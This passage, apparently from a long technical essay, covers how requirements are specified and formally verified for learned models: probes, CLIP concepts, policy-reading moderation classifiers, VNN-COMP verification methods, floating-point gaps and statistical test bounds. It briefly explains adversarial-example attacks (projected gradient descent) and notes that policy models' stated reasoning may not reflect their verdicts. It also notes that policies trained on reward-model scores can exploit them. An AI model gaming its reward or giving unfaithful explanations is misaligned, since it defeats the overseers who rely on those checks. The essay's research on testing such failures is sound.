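They also suggest splitting the system into a perception part, p, which estimates the scene parameters from the image, and a reasoning part, which chooses an action from those estimates. The difference between s and p(g(s)) must never exceed a tolerance ε, much like the mine's 5 kg. The reasoning part then works on a short list of named quantities, so engineers can check it separately and recheck it when the traffic rules change, without repeating the work on perception.

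The specification in this scheme contains nothing learned, but it defines "pedestrian" as whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. The team acknowledges that the images have to be realistic and varied enough to represent real roads. Even a proof that covered every possible setting would not cover a person in a carnival costume if the simulator had no such costumes.

The paper's demonstration is tiny. Its simulator only draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black square, and the network must signal a change of direction if any obstacle is in the bottom half. Even a 9 × 9 square has 2^81 versions, about 2.4 × 10^24, so covering them all takes a proof. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the 2019 text leaves the experimental results to a later version. This kind of obstacle is also a rare example of a concept that can be defined in pixels. Applying the method to a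 real simulator would mean describing that simulator in logical formulas, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Training a second network to mark the relevant inputs

Simulators don't help engineers write requirements about photographs of a real road. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2019) examines a network from Audi that takes camera images and computes the next point a car should steer towards. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" is easy to specify because the output is a position, but nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on the image.

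One solution is to learn the concept from examples. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and a small second network learns to reproduce the labels. Its input is the activations of the network being verified, which are the numbers that the network's internal units produce, taken from a layer near the output. A solver then searches for activations that would make the second network output "bends right" while the first outputs "far left". If none exist, the first network never outputs "far left" for an image that the second marks as a right bend.

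Searching all possible activations would include many that no real road produces, so the team recorded the range of each unit's activation on the training images, and sometimes the range of differences between neighbouring units, and restricted the proof to those ranges. A monitor in the car must warn whenever an activation falls outside them. Using images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, the team could prove the requirement about steering far left, but not the more demanding one that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right.

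The proof also assumes that the second network is right about bends on every image, including ones it has never processed. Cheng and colleagues state this assumption and show what happens without it. If one image in 50 shows a right bend that the second network fails to mark, the proof doesn't cover those images, and the guarantee becomes statistical. The target is still underspecified because the second network's concept of a bend is also learned, and an error rate measured on the A9 may not hold on a mountain road.

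The method failed outright for some conditions. The team trained a second network to recognise traffic in the adjacent lanes, but it did hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the steering network discarding the information before the layer they were using, because choosing a direction did not require it.

### Stating requirements in human concepts

Labelling images for every new condition is slow, so Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers), and is trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. They measure the strength of a concept in a picture by the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the concept's.

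With this measure, an engineer can write a requirement such as "if the classifier's answer is *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*". To check it, the team takes these steps:

1. They write several captions for each concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the captions' vectors to get the concept's direction.
2. They train a map that converts the internal vectors of the classifier under test into CLIP's vectors.
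3. They draw a box around the internal vectors that the classifier produces for pictures it calls trucks.
4. A solver searches the box for a vector that the classifier would call a truck and for which "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels".

The requirement is in plain words, but their meaning comes from CLIP and the map, both of which are learned. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to that interpretation. They tested the interpretation on real pictures by checking whether the concepts that belong to a class were stronger than those that don't. For trucks they mostly were, except when the concept was "text". They then attempted proofs only for comparisons that had held on more than 95% of the training pictures. This sensibly avoids meaningless requirements, but it also removes some that the classifier might have failed for good reason.

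Even a successful proof of this kind covers less than the pedestrian requirement. It would show that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the picture's wheels count for more than any ears, but not that the classifier recognises every truck.

### Inspecting the model's activations

Cheng and colleagues' second network is what interpretability researchers call a probe, a small classifier trained on another model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe for "wheels" needs pictures that people have labelled as showing wheels or not, so it has the same weakness as the car-and-tank rule. Two probes can separate the labelled pictures perfectly and still disagree about a new one.

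A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, a large set of directions. For any input, a weighted sum of a few of these directions roughly reproduces the model's activations. Researchers then name each direction after looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. If those inputs are all pictures of wheels, "wheels" is a reasonable name, but it is a guess from examples, and the direction may also respond to pictures of dinner plates that the researchers did not examine. In both methods the directions are learned, and their link to a human concept depends on a sample of inputs.

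Other researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for some behaviour. They usually check a circuit by holding the rest of the network at fixed values and seeing whether the circuit still gives the same outputs on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead joined the circuit and the full network into one model with a shared input, and used a solver to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of chosen pictures. Circuits found by sampling failed this check, since tiny changes to a picture could make their outputs differ from the full network's.

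A toy network in their work shows how several explanations can be equally faithful. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals x₂. One circuit passes on x₂. Another combines x₁ with a second part that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, which also gives x₂ every time. Each circuit reproduces the network's output exactly, but an engineer who found only the second would conclude that the network relies on x₁.

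A proof of this kind establishes that the circuit matches the network, but not that either matches the concept people had in mind. If the network confuses buses with tanks, a faithful circuit will too. Inspecting the circuit might usefully reveal why, but only if the inspector can recognise what it computes.

### Classifiers that read the content policy

A more direct approach in content moderation is to give the model the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can edit the policy at any time without retraining the model.

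The text is now part of the running system, but a learned model still interprets it. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts, so labels are used at an earlier stage. *Shieldstral* (2026) shows that the last step can be almost the same as an ordinary classifier's. Its model receives a written question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and scores "yes" and "no" separately. The software converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1 and applies a cut-off of 0.5. The target profile is therefore still every input with a learned score above a cut-off, even though the question is written.

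OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two models scored 46.3% and 43.6%. The measure is strict, since with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score only about 47%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. It also warns that the model's written reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy, so a moderator can't simply assume that it explains the verdict.

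A written policy lets testers change it and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". A small general-purpose model switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard, a model built to apply written policies, switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should change nothing, also changed many verdicts.

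Song and colleagues ran a similar test with images, pairing a policy that allows an image with one that blocks it. A model got credit only if it was right under both. One specialised classifier did moderately well on ordinary scoring but got 3% of these pairs right. The best general-purpose model in their July 2026 comparison, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, got 51%. The team also trained its own model on such pairs, and it reached 72%. *SingGuard* (2026) likewise warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's judgment will change. Its developers also trained on content whose correct verdict changes with the rules, using one language model to write the new rules and others to check them.

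These scores are poor, but the tests are an advance. "Reordering the rules must not change the verdict" is a complete written requirement, and a tester can check it on any post without knowing whether the post is hateful. Checking "Deleting the only rule that a post breaks must make it acceptable" requires knowing which rule the post breaks. Neither requirement defines hate speech, and a classifier that ignored the policy would pass the first, but together they can show that a classifier is not applying the policy it was given.

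### Whether another learned component adds evidence

Most of these attempts to write a specification face the same objection. To check a learned pedestrian detector, a tester needs some way of telling which pictures contain pedestrians. If the tester uses another trained model for this, that model also lacks a specification, and somebody has to check it too, perhaps with a third.

A second model can still catch a detector's mistakes if the two models make different ones. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians and a separate checker also misses 5%. If the misses are independent, only 0.25% of pedestrians go undetected. If the checker misses exactly the same people as the detector, 5% go undetected and the checker adds nothing. Testers can measure the overlap only on pictures that people have labeled correctly, and an overlap that is small in daylight may become large in fog.

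Cheng and colleagues' second network is likely to repeat the first network's mistakes, because it depends on the first network's activations and can't recover what the first has discarded. CLIP is more promising because it learned from different data. But Mangal and colleagues found a picture of a plane that the classifier under test labeled a ship. CLIP classified the picture itself correctly, yet when they mapped the classifier's internal vector into CLIP's space, the result was "ship". The map carried over the classifier's mistake, so CLIP no longer provided an independent check here.

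The simulator avoids the regress because its scene parameters are known rather than inferred. Engineers can use cameras on real streets to investigate whether the simulated road resembles the real one, but they can't settle that question by proof.

To label their benchmark, Song and colleagues had three models answer 53 factual questions about each image, and all three agreed on 97.5% of the answers. Models trained on similar pictures and text may well agree on a wrong answer, so the team's human checks are stronger evidence that the labels are correct than the models' agreement is.

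The way they divided the work is more useful. The models answered only narrow questions, such as whether an image shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and written rules turned the answers into verdicts. People can check a narrow answer more easily than they can decide whether an image is "acceptable", and they can debate a rule without examining a model. The rules are again hand-specified signatures, but like Robometer's 0.6 limit, they apply to a learned model's output. If each of the 53 answers had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 41% of images would have at least one wrong answer, although many of those errors would not affect the verdict.

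## What formal verification can prove about a learned model

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written requirement for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. This is possible for a trained model because the model is an exact calculation, even though nobody has written a specification for a learned concept such as "pedestrian". Researchers have done it for networks with millions of weights. With a learned concept, finding a requirement worth proving is often harder than proving it.

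### Every input in a set

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It needs a model f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ that the output should have. It then tries to prove that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In the paper proof for the mine, X was every load of 145 kg or less combined with every error of up to 5 kg, and ψ was "the fuze does not fire". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that in practice verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. Finding one disproves the statement, and showing that none exists proves it.

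Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), include a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, and its output is usually close to the larger one. For 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. A tester with only these results might conclude that the network computes the maximum to within 0.25. But for 100 and 0 it returns 107.9, which is the largest error for any pair of numbers from 0 to 100. Using the weights, an engineer can prove that the output is within 7.9 of the larger input for every pair in that range.

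### Interval propagation by hand

The cheapest way to prove something about a whole set of inputs is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Consider a network with two inputs that makes this calculation:

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x1 + x2)
- score = h1 + h2 − 1

The function relu(z) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a positive score means "tank". A reading of x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 scores 1, and the engineers want to prove that the answer stays "tank" if each input is off by up to 0.1. So x1 can range from 0.9 to 1.1, and x2 from −0.1 to 0.1.

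1. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. The sum x1 + x2 also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Both ranges are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged.
4. Adding the ranges gives 1.6 to 2.4, and subtracting 1 gives a score between 0.6 and 1.4.

The whole range is positive, so the answer is "tank" for all of the infinitely many readings in the set.

The true range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.2. Both relu inputs stay positive, so the score equals (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1, which simplifies to 2x1 − 1. Interval propagation gets a lower end of 0.6 because it uses x2 = 0.1 for the difference and x2 = −0.1 for the sum, although no single reading can have both values. The computed range always contains the true one, so a positive lower end still proves the property. A negative lower end would not settle whether the property holds.

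The excess width can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method, CROWN, with interval propagation in parts of some networks. The final bounds changed by less than 6 in networks with four layers of 256 units, but by almost 800 in a network with six layers. CROWN bounds each output by linear expressions in the original inputs, so in the example above x2 cancels out and the result is exactly 0.8 to 1.2. When a relu's input could be positive or negative, CROWN encloses the relu between two straight lines, which brings back some of the excess.

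### Splitting the set

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the score is at least 0.7. Interval propagation gives a bound of only 0.6, so they cut the set in two at x2 = 0. In the half where x2 is between 0 and 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8 and the sum is at least 0.9, so the score is at least 0.7. In the other half, the bounds on the difference and the sum swap, so the score is again at least 0.7, which completes the proof. Cutting the set in half along x1 would not have helped, because the half with the lower values of x1 would still have a bound of 0.6.

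In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds on the network's output, splits any piece of the input region where they are too loose, and repeats until it has proved the property everywhere, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can also split on whether a particular relu is active. Once that is fixed for every relu, the network is a linear function and exact bounds are easy to compute. But 300 undecided relus could produce 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90. A good verifier settles most of these cases in groups, though it isn't guaranteed to.

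Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but every known method that always finds the answer takes exponential time in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the proof to the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, which showed that networks can encode logic puzzles. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe test problems built this way in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each input stands for a statement that is either true (1) or false (0), and one output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy a given formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

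Some verifiers, called incomplete, skip the splitting and return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. They are much faster than complete verifiers, and their proofs are just as trustworthy if their code has no bugs.

### Rules about aircraft

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which research teams run their verifiers on the same networks and requirements. One of its standard problems comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The problem uses 45 networks, each with about 13,000 adjustable parameters. The five inputs are physical quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

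With inputs like these, an engineer can write rules that a pilot would understand. One rule is that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. The condition is a set of ranges, much like a missile-defence signature, so X is easy to write down. The competition checks four of its ten rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and a few never finished. In the 2025 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each problem.

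A network could satisfy all ten rules and still give bad advice in situations the rules don't cover, so the rules don't define good advice. But each proof holds for every situation its rule covers.

The same method could answer the question that nobody asked about Patriot before the war. Suppose a trained classifier replaced the written missile criteria but still received only speed, altitude, descent angle and the IFF reply. An engineer could define X as every combination of these inputs that a Tornado might produce on the published approach with its IFF not working, then use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier never outputs "anti-radiation missile" for any input in X. This check would not require readable criteria, because the officer's question was about named physical quantities. If the classifier received radar images instead, the engineer would first have to define which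 images a landing Tornado can produce.

Verifiers can also prove monotonicity, the property that let testers check the mine with only two loads. The 2026 competition added 50 monotonicity problems about ACAS Xu networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If a verifier proves that a learned score never falls as one input rises, tests just below and just above a threshold become informative again for that input.

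The competition's old file format could not express monotonicity requirements, because they compare a network's outputs for two different inputs. The new format, released in 2026, can express them, and it can also state requirements about several networks at once. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification language that can do this too. In one example, the outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 for every input of five numbers between 0 and 1. Proving such a requirement for two networks trained with different random seeds would limit how far they can disagree, which the held-out tests of image classifiers and speech recognisers could not do.

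### Pictures and small changes

Image classifiers have no comparable inputs to write rules about, which is why most research, as Alberti and colleagues observe, has concentrated on local robustness instead. A model f is locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ within a distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change in any one pixel value. Stating the requirement takes only a picture and a number, so nobody has to define "pedestrian".

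Interest in this property comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. A common attack, projected gradient descent, works like training, but it adjusts the picture instead of the weights and moves in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it pulls any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. To prepare one set of VNN-COMP problems, the designers ran this attack for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

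A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples. SoundnessBench, a set of problems, contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for such attacks to find. A proof of local robustness shows that no attack within ε can succeed.

A proof of local robustness around a known illegal image would be useful to a content platform. Hash matching tolerates small changes to such an image, and the proof would guarantee a similar tolerance in a trained classifier, with an exact limit. Nobody could get the image past the classifier by changing each pixel by at most ε. Someone could still try cropping or mirroring it, which changes many pixels by much more than ε, and the proof would not apply to new images.

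Three problems from the 2025 competition show how the requirement depends on the kind of input:

| Model | Parameters | Numbers in each input | What a verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 5 | Rules about the positions and speeds of two aircraft |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The class stays the same when certain pixels change slightly |
| safeNLP, a sentence classifier | 4 thousand | 30 | Every point in a box around some reworded sentences gets the same class |

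VGGNet16 is over 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, so proving anything about it is an achievement. But the property being verified is much weaker than those verified for ACAS Xu. Some of the VGGNet16 verification problems allow a single pixel to change and others allow every pixel to change, but none of them concerns what the picture shows.

The changes are usually tiny. In the competition's problems for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, ε is 1/255, or one level of brightness. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one level up or down, a single proof covers about 10^1,465 of the roughly 10^7,398 possible pictures of that size. Nearly all the pictures it covers would look the same as the original to a person.

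Other problems involve a moving camera. In a set called MetaRoom, the verifier must show that a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera shifts by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Camera movements are more realistic than arbitrary pixel changes, but a robot's camera moves much further than this between frames.

### Proving that a wrong answer is stable

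The definition of local robustness does not include the correct answer. Suppose the reading x1 = 1, x2 = 0 in the earlier example came from a school bus. The proof is still valid, and it guarantees that the network will classify the bus as a tank under any sensor error of up to 0.1.

The two vision transformers in the competition classified 60% and 62% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A verifier could well prove local robustness for some of the pictures they misclassified.

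Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a stricter definition, which requires the model to assign the labeled class to every input within ε of the original picture. A model that misclassifies the original picture therefore fails. But the proof now depends on the label being right, and it assumes that the same label is right for every nearby picture.

That assumption fails wherever a small change alters the true class. A fuze with an exact 150 kg threshold should not fire at 149 kg but should fire at 151 kg, so a fuze that is locally robust at 149 kg with an ε of 2 kg must be wrong at one of those weights. In the drawer task, video frames of the drawer 53 mm and 55 mm open may look almost identical, yet only the second counts as a success. A more serious case is a child far down the road who changes only a dozen pixels. A proof that a detector outputs "no pedestrian" whatever those pixels contain would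 also prove that it misses the child.

Requiring local robustness everywhere would make a classifier useless, because it would have to give every picture the same class. If ε is one brightness level, a person could turn any picture into any other in at most 255 steps, changing each pixel by at most one level per step. If no step can change the class, the first and last pictures must have the same class.

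So somebody has to choose which pictures should have a robust neighbourhood and how large each neighbourhood should be. Choosing well means judging how far a picture can change before it shows something else. That judgment is part of the missing definition of the concept, and the verifier can't supply it. People often set one ε for a whole collection, though it can be too small for a clear photograph of a tank and too large for a blurred one.

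Another option is to define X with a program that draws images, as in the simulator proposal. Some competition problems do this with a trained image generator. Its inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network must estimate that distance correctly from the generated image. This requirement is meaningful and has only five inputs, even though the combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. But unlike a simulator, the generator is a trained model, so nobody can guarantee that its image for "20 metres" shows a vehicle 20 metres away. Requirements written in concepts such as "wheels" depend on a learned component in the same way.

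### Sentences as points in space

Text has no brightness levels to adjust, so verifiers usually work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts sentences. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the safeNLP problems use them. One of the two datasets is about recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is about medical questions to a chatbot. The designers take these steps:

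1. They reword each sentence of the "positive" class in ways meant to preserve its meaning, by changing characters or words, or by having a language model rewrite it.
2. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts the rewordings into embeddings, which in these problems have 30 numbers each.
3. The designers draw the smallest box that contains all of these points.
4. A verifier tries to prove that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class.

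The last step is easy by the standards of the competition. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units, and each of the 1,080 problems in the 2025 set had a 20-second time limit.

The weakness of this method is that the box includes points far from any rewording. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that two rewordings were at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4). The smallest box around them also contains (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1), although neither rewording is near those corners. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, over a billion, and a few dozen rewordings can be near hardly any of them. Most of the box may not correspond to any sentence, and some of it may correspond to sentences with a different meaning. For example, "Are you a robot?" and "Are you good with robots?" share most of their words, so the second could fall in a box drawn around versions of the first, and the proof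 would then guarantee a wrong answer for it.

A box can also be too small. A user may word the same question differently from all of the designers' rewordings, and if the embedding of that wording lies outside the box, the proof does not apply.

Alberti and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for a mismatch between what a person specifies and the transformed inputs that the verifier checks. Their example is the rescaling of inputs before they reach a network. Text has a much larger gap of the same kind, because people want a guarantee about what sentences mean, while the proof covers only the points that represent them. Software can easily check whether a new sentence lands inside a verified box, and if it does, the classifier's answer is certain. A reader still has to judge whether the new sentence means the same as the original.

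An alternative to the box is to list the sentences and test each one. If each of ten words has five permitted substitutes, there are 6^10 combinations, about 60 million, and a computer can run a small classifier on all of them. This avoids empty regions, but someone has to approve the substitutes. Replacing "sick" with "ill" preserves the meaning of "I feel sick", but it can turn the insult "you people are sick" into a remark about health. Checking against a substitution list that ignores context would therefore require the same label for two sentences that should have different ones.

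### The program that actually runs

A proof about a network may not hold for the software that runs it. Suppose a program divides each pixel value by 255 and then by 0.25 before passing it to the network, so that one brightness level becomes about 0.016. If a verifier proves robustness for all changes of up to 0.01 in the network's inputs, the proof covers only the unchanged picture, because stored pixels change by whole levels. An engineer who thought that 0.01 referred to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 would expect the proof to cover changes of up to two levels.

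Rounding can make a proof about a network wrong for the program that runs it. Most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a function used in some networks, x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at a number 0.000003 higher. A correct proof that the formula is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program.

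These differences have affected the competition's results. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another. A verifier called NNV had no incorrect results when they accepted only exact violations, but 19 when they also accepted violations that fell short by up to a millionth. Under the 2026 rules, only an exact violation on a fixed reference system can overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts reproducible, but borderline cases can still give different results on other systems.

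One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170 thousand parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest.

### What the competition results show

In the main part of the 2025 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems, with proofs for 1,493 and counterexamples for 1,082. These figures measure the verifier's performance, not how often networks are safe, because the designers choose challenging problems. For the vision transformers, they removed pictures on which an attack succeeded or for which a simple method already found a proof.

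The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the established techniques with a fast version of branch and bound that its creators think may be new.

The largest model in the competition was still VGGNet16, from a 2022 problem set. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a written content policy, has about 20 billion parameters, roughly 150 times as many. Reward models built on language models are often in the same range. Memory is one obstacle to verifying models of that size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39% on some wide networks by dividing the weights between two processors, which helps but is far from enough.

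Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a verdict of "proved" depends on the verifier's code being correct. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. They also include problems with known answers, such as SoundnessBench, where every property is false, so a claimed proof points to a bug. Requiring verifiers to output proofs that can be examined would be a stronger safeguard, and it would matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues name this requirement as a long-term goal.

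### When proofs become cheap

AI-written proofs with such a check already exist for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal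 check.

That is an average of about 750,000 lines of proof for each test program, far more than anyone could review, but nobody has to because a separate program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued ten months earlier that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Proofs that take less expert labour could help with some of the problems in this section. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, which is what a processor runs, so similar work might close the gap between an idealised network and its rounded version. AI can also write better verifiers, as vibecheck's second place suggests. AI may help less with large networks, because expert labour was the main obstacle to proving ordinary software correct, whereas network verifiers already run automatically and are limited by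 computation and memory.

The main obstacle for learned concepts is stating the requirement formally. All 239 proofs share essentially one requirement, that the program must exit normally, and anyone can state it without knowing what a particular library is for. The ACAS Xu rules took more thought, but an expert could still write them as ranges of distance and speed. "Flag hate speech" and "prefer the better answer" have no such form, so even a better prover could not verify them. A language model could propose thousands of candidate requirements, but people would have to decide which of them express what they meant.

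A platform could use Anthropic's approach to prove that its moderation software never crashes on an uploaded file under 64 MB. This would be useful because strangers choose the files. But the proof would still hold if someone had reversed every label in the classifier's training data, so it would not show that the classifier's decisions are correct.

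## What test results support

Testers measure how often a trained model decides correctly by running it on labelled examples and counting the errors. Mine testers also count errors, but their results support broader conclusions.

Extra weight can only push a mine's fuze towards firing, so a mine that does not fire at 145 kg will not fire at 50 kg either. Testers have no such rule for a classifier, so they cannot infer from its recognising one photograph of a tank that it will recognise the next. If they pick test photographs at random from the same source as those the classifier will receive in use, they can estimate how often it will be wrong, but they cannot predict which photographs it will get wrong.

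### Three thousand tests without an error

Suppose the classifier makes no errors in 3,000 such tests. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The testers look for the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a system's error rate were above 0.1%, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing about 3,000 tests without an error. Testers who see such a run can therefore state 0.1% as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. For any large number n of tests without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n.

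*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's error rate as the total probability of encountering, in use, the inputs that the model gets wrong. This is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, so an established measure of reliability applies to learned models. The error rate depends as much on the mix of inputs, which engineers call the operational profile, as on the model.

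Now suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 pictures showed buses. The classifier got all 30 right, but the 95% upper bound for buses alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. If the army then moves the system from open country to a city where 40% of the vehicles are buses, the bound on the overall error rate becomes

0.4 × 9.5% + 0.6 × 0.1% ≈ 3.9%.

That is almost 40 times the original figure, even though the classifier has not changed. The confidence is also lower, because the calculation needs both the bound for buses and the bound for everything else to hold, and the chance of that is only about 90%. A simple remedy is to calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises the overall bound to about 4.7%.

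The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 pictures show only 30 vehicles, photographed 100 times each, they may provide a lot of evidence about those 30 vehicles but little about others. For a vehicle the testers have never photographed, the sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 9.5% than to 0.1%.

A bound on the error rate from test results does not hold when somebody chooses the inputs. If a classifier wrongly passes one image in 1,000, a user who finds such an image can upload it repeatedly. Reward models have a related problem, because training a policy on their scores changes the mix of answers they score.

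### One failure in a billion hours

For some machines, even a 0.1% failure rate is far too high. Designers of aircraft controls may aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that claim by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would have to run for 342,000 years, or 10,000 copies for 34 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that exactly met this target would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so even testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

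Engineers could also try to fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Running several separately written versions and taking a vote does not avoid the problem. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually fail together ten times in 100 million hours, their failures are not independent, but Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of noticing.

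Systems that make few decisions, such as a weapon that seldom has to classify anything, are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the first failure in 1.3 years, after about 417 million tests. But Butler and Finelli note that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. For a learned concept, a person usually does this by looking at a picture. At five seconds a picture, the labelling would take about 290 years of full-time work, and the labellers' mistakes would vastly outnumber the classifier's.

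These limits also apply to hand-written software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". But engineers can examine the code of a small enough hand-written program and argue that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could argue this for a learned model in a real application, because its failures are too easy to find.

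### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Aircraft makers therefore combine test results with evidence from inside the program, such as structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have run. The simplest version, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that have run at least once. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the avionics standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which includes tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

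Take the invented rule "fire if the object is fast or descending steeply, and it sends no friendly reply". Four tests are enough:

| Test | Fast | Steep | No reply | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
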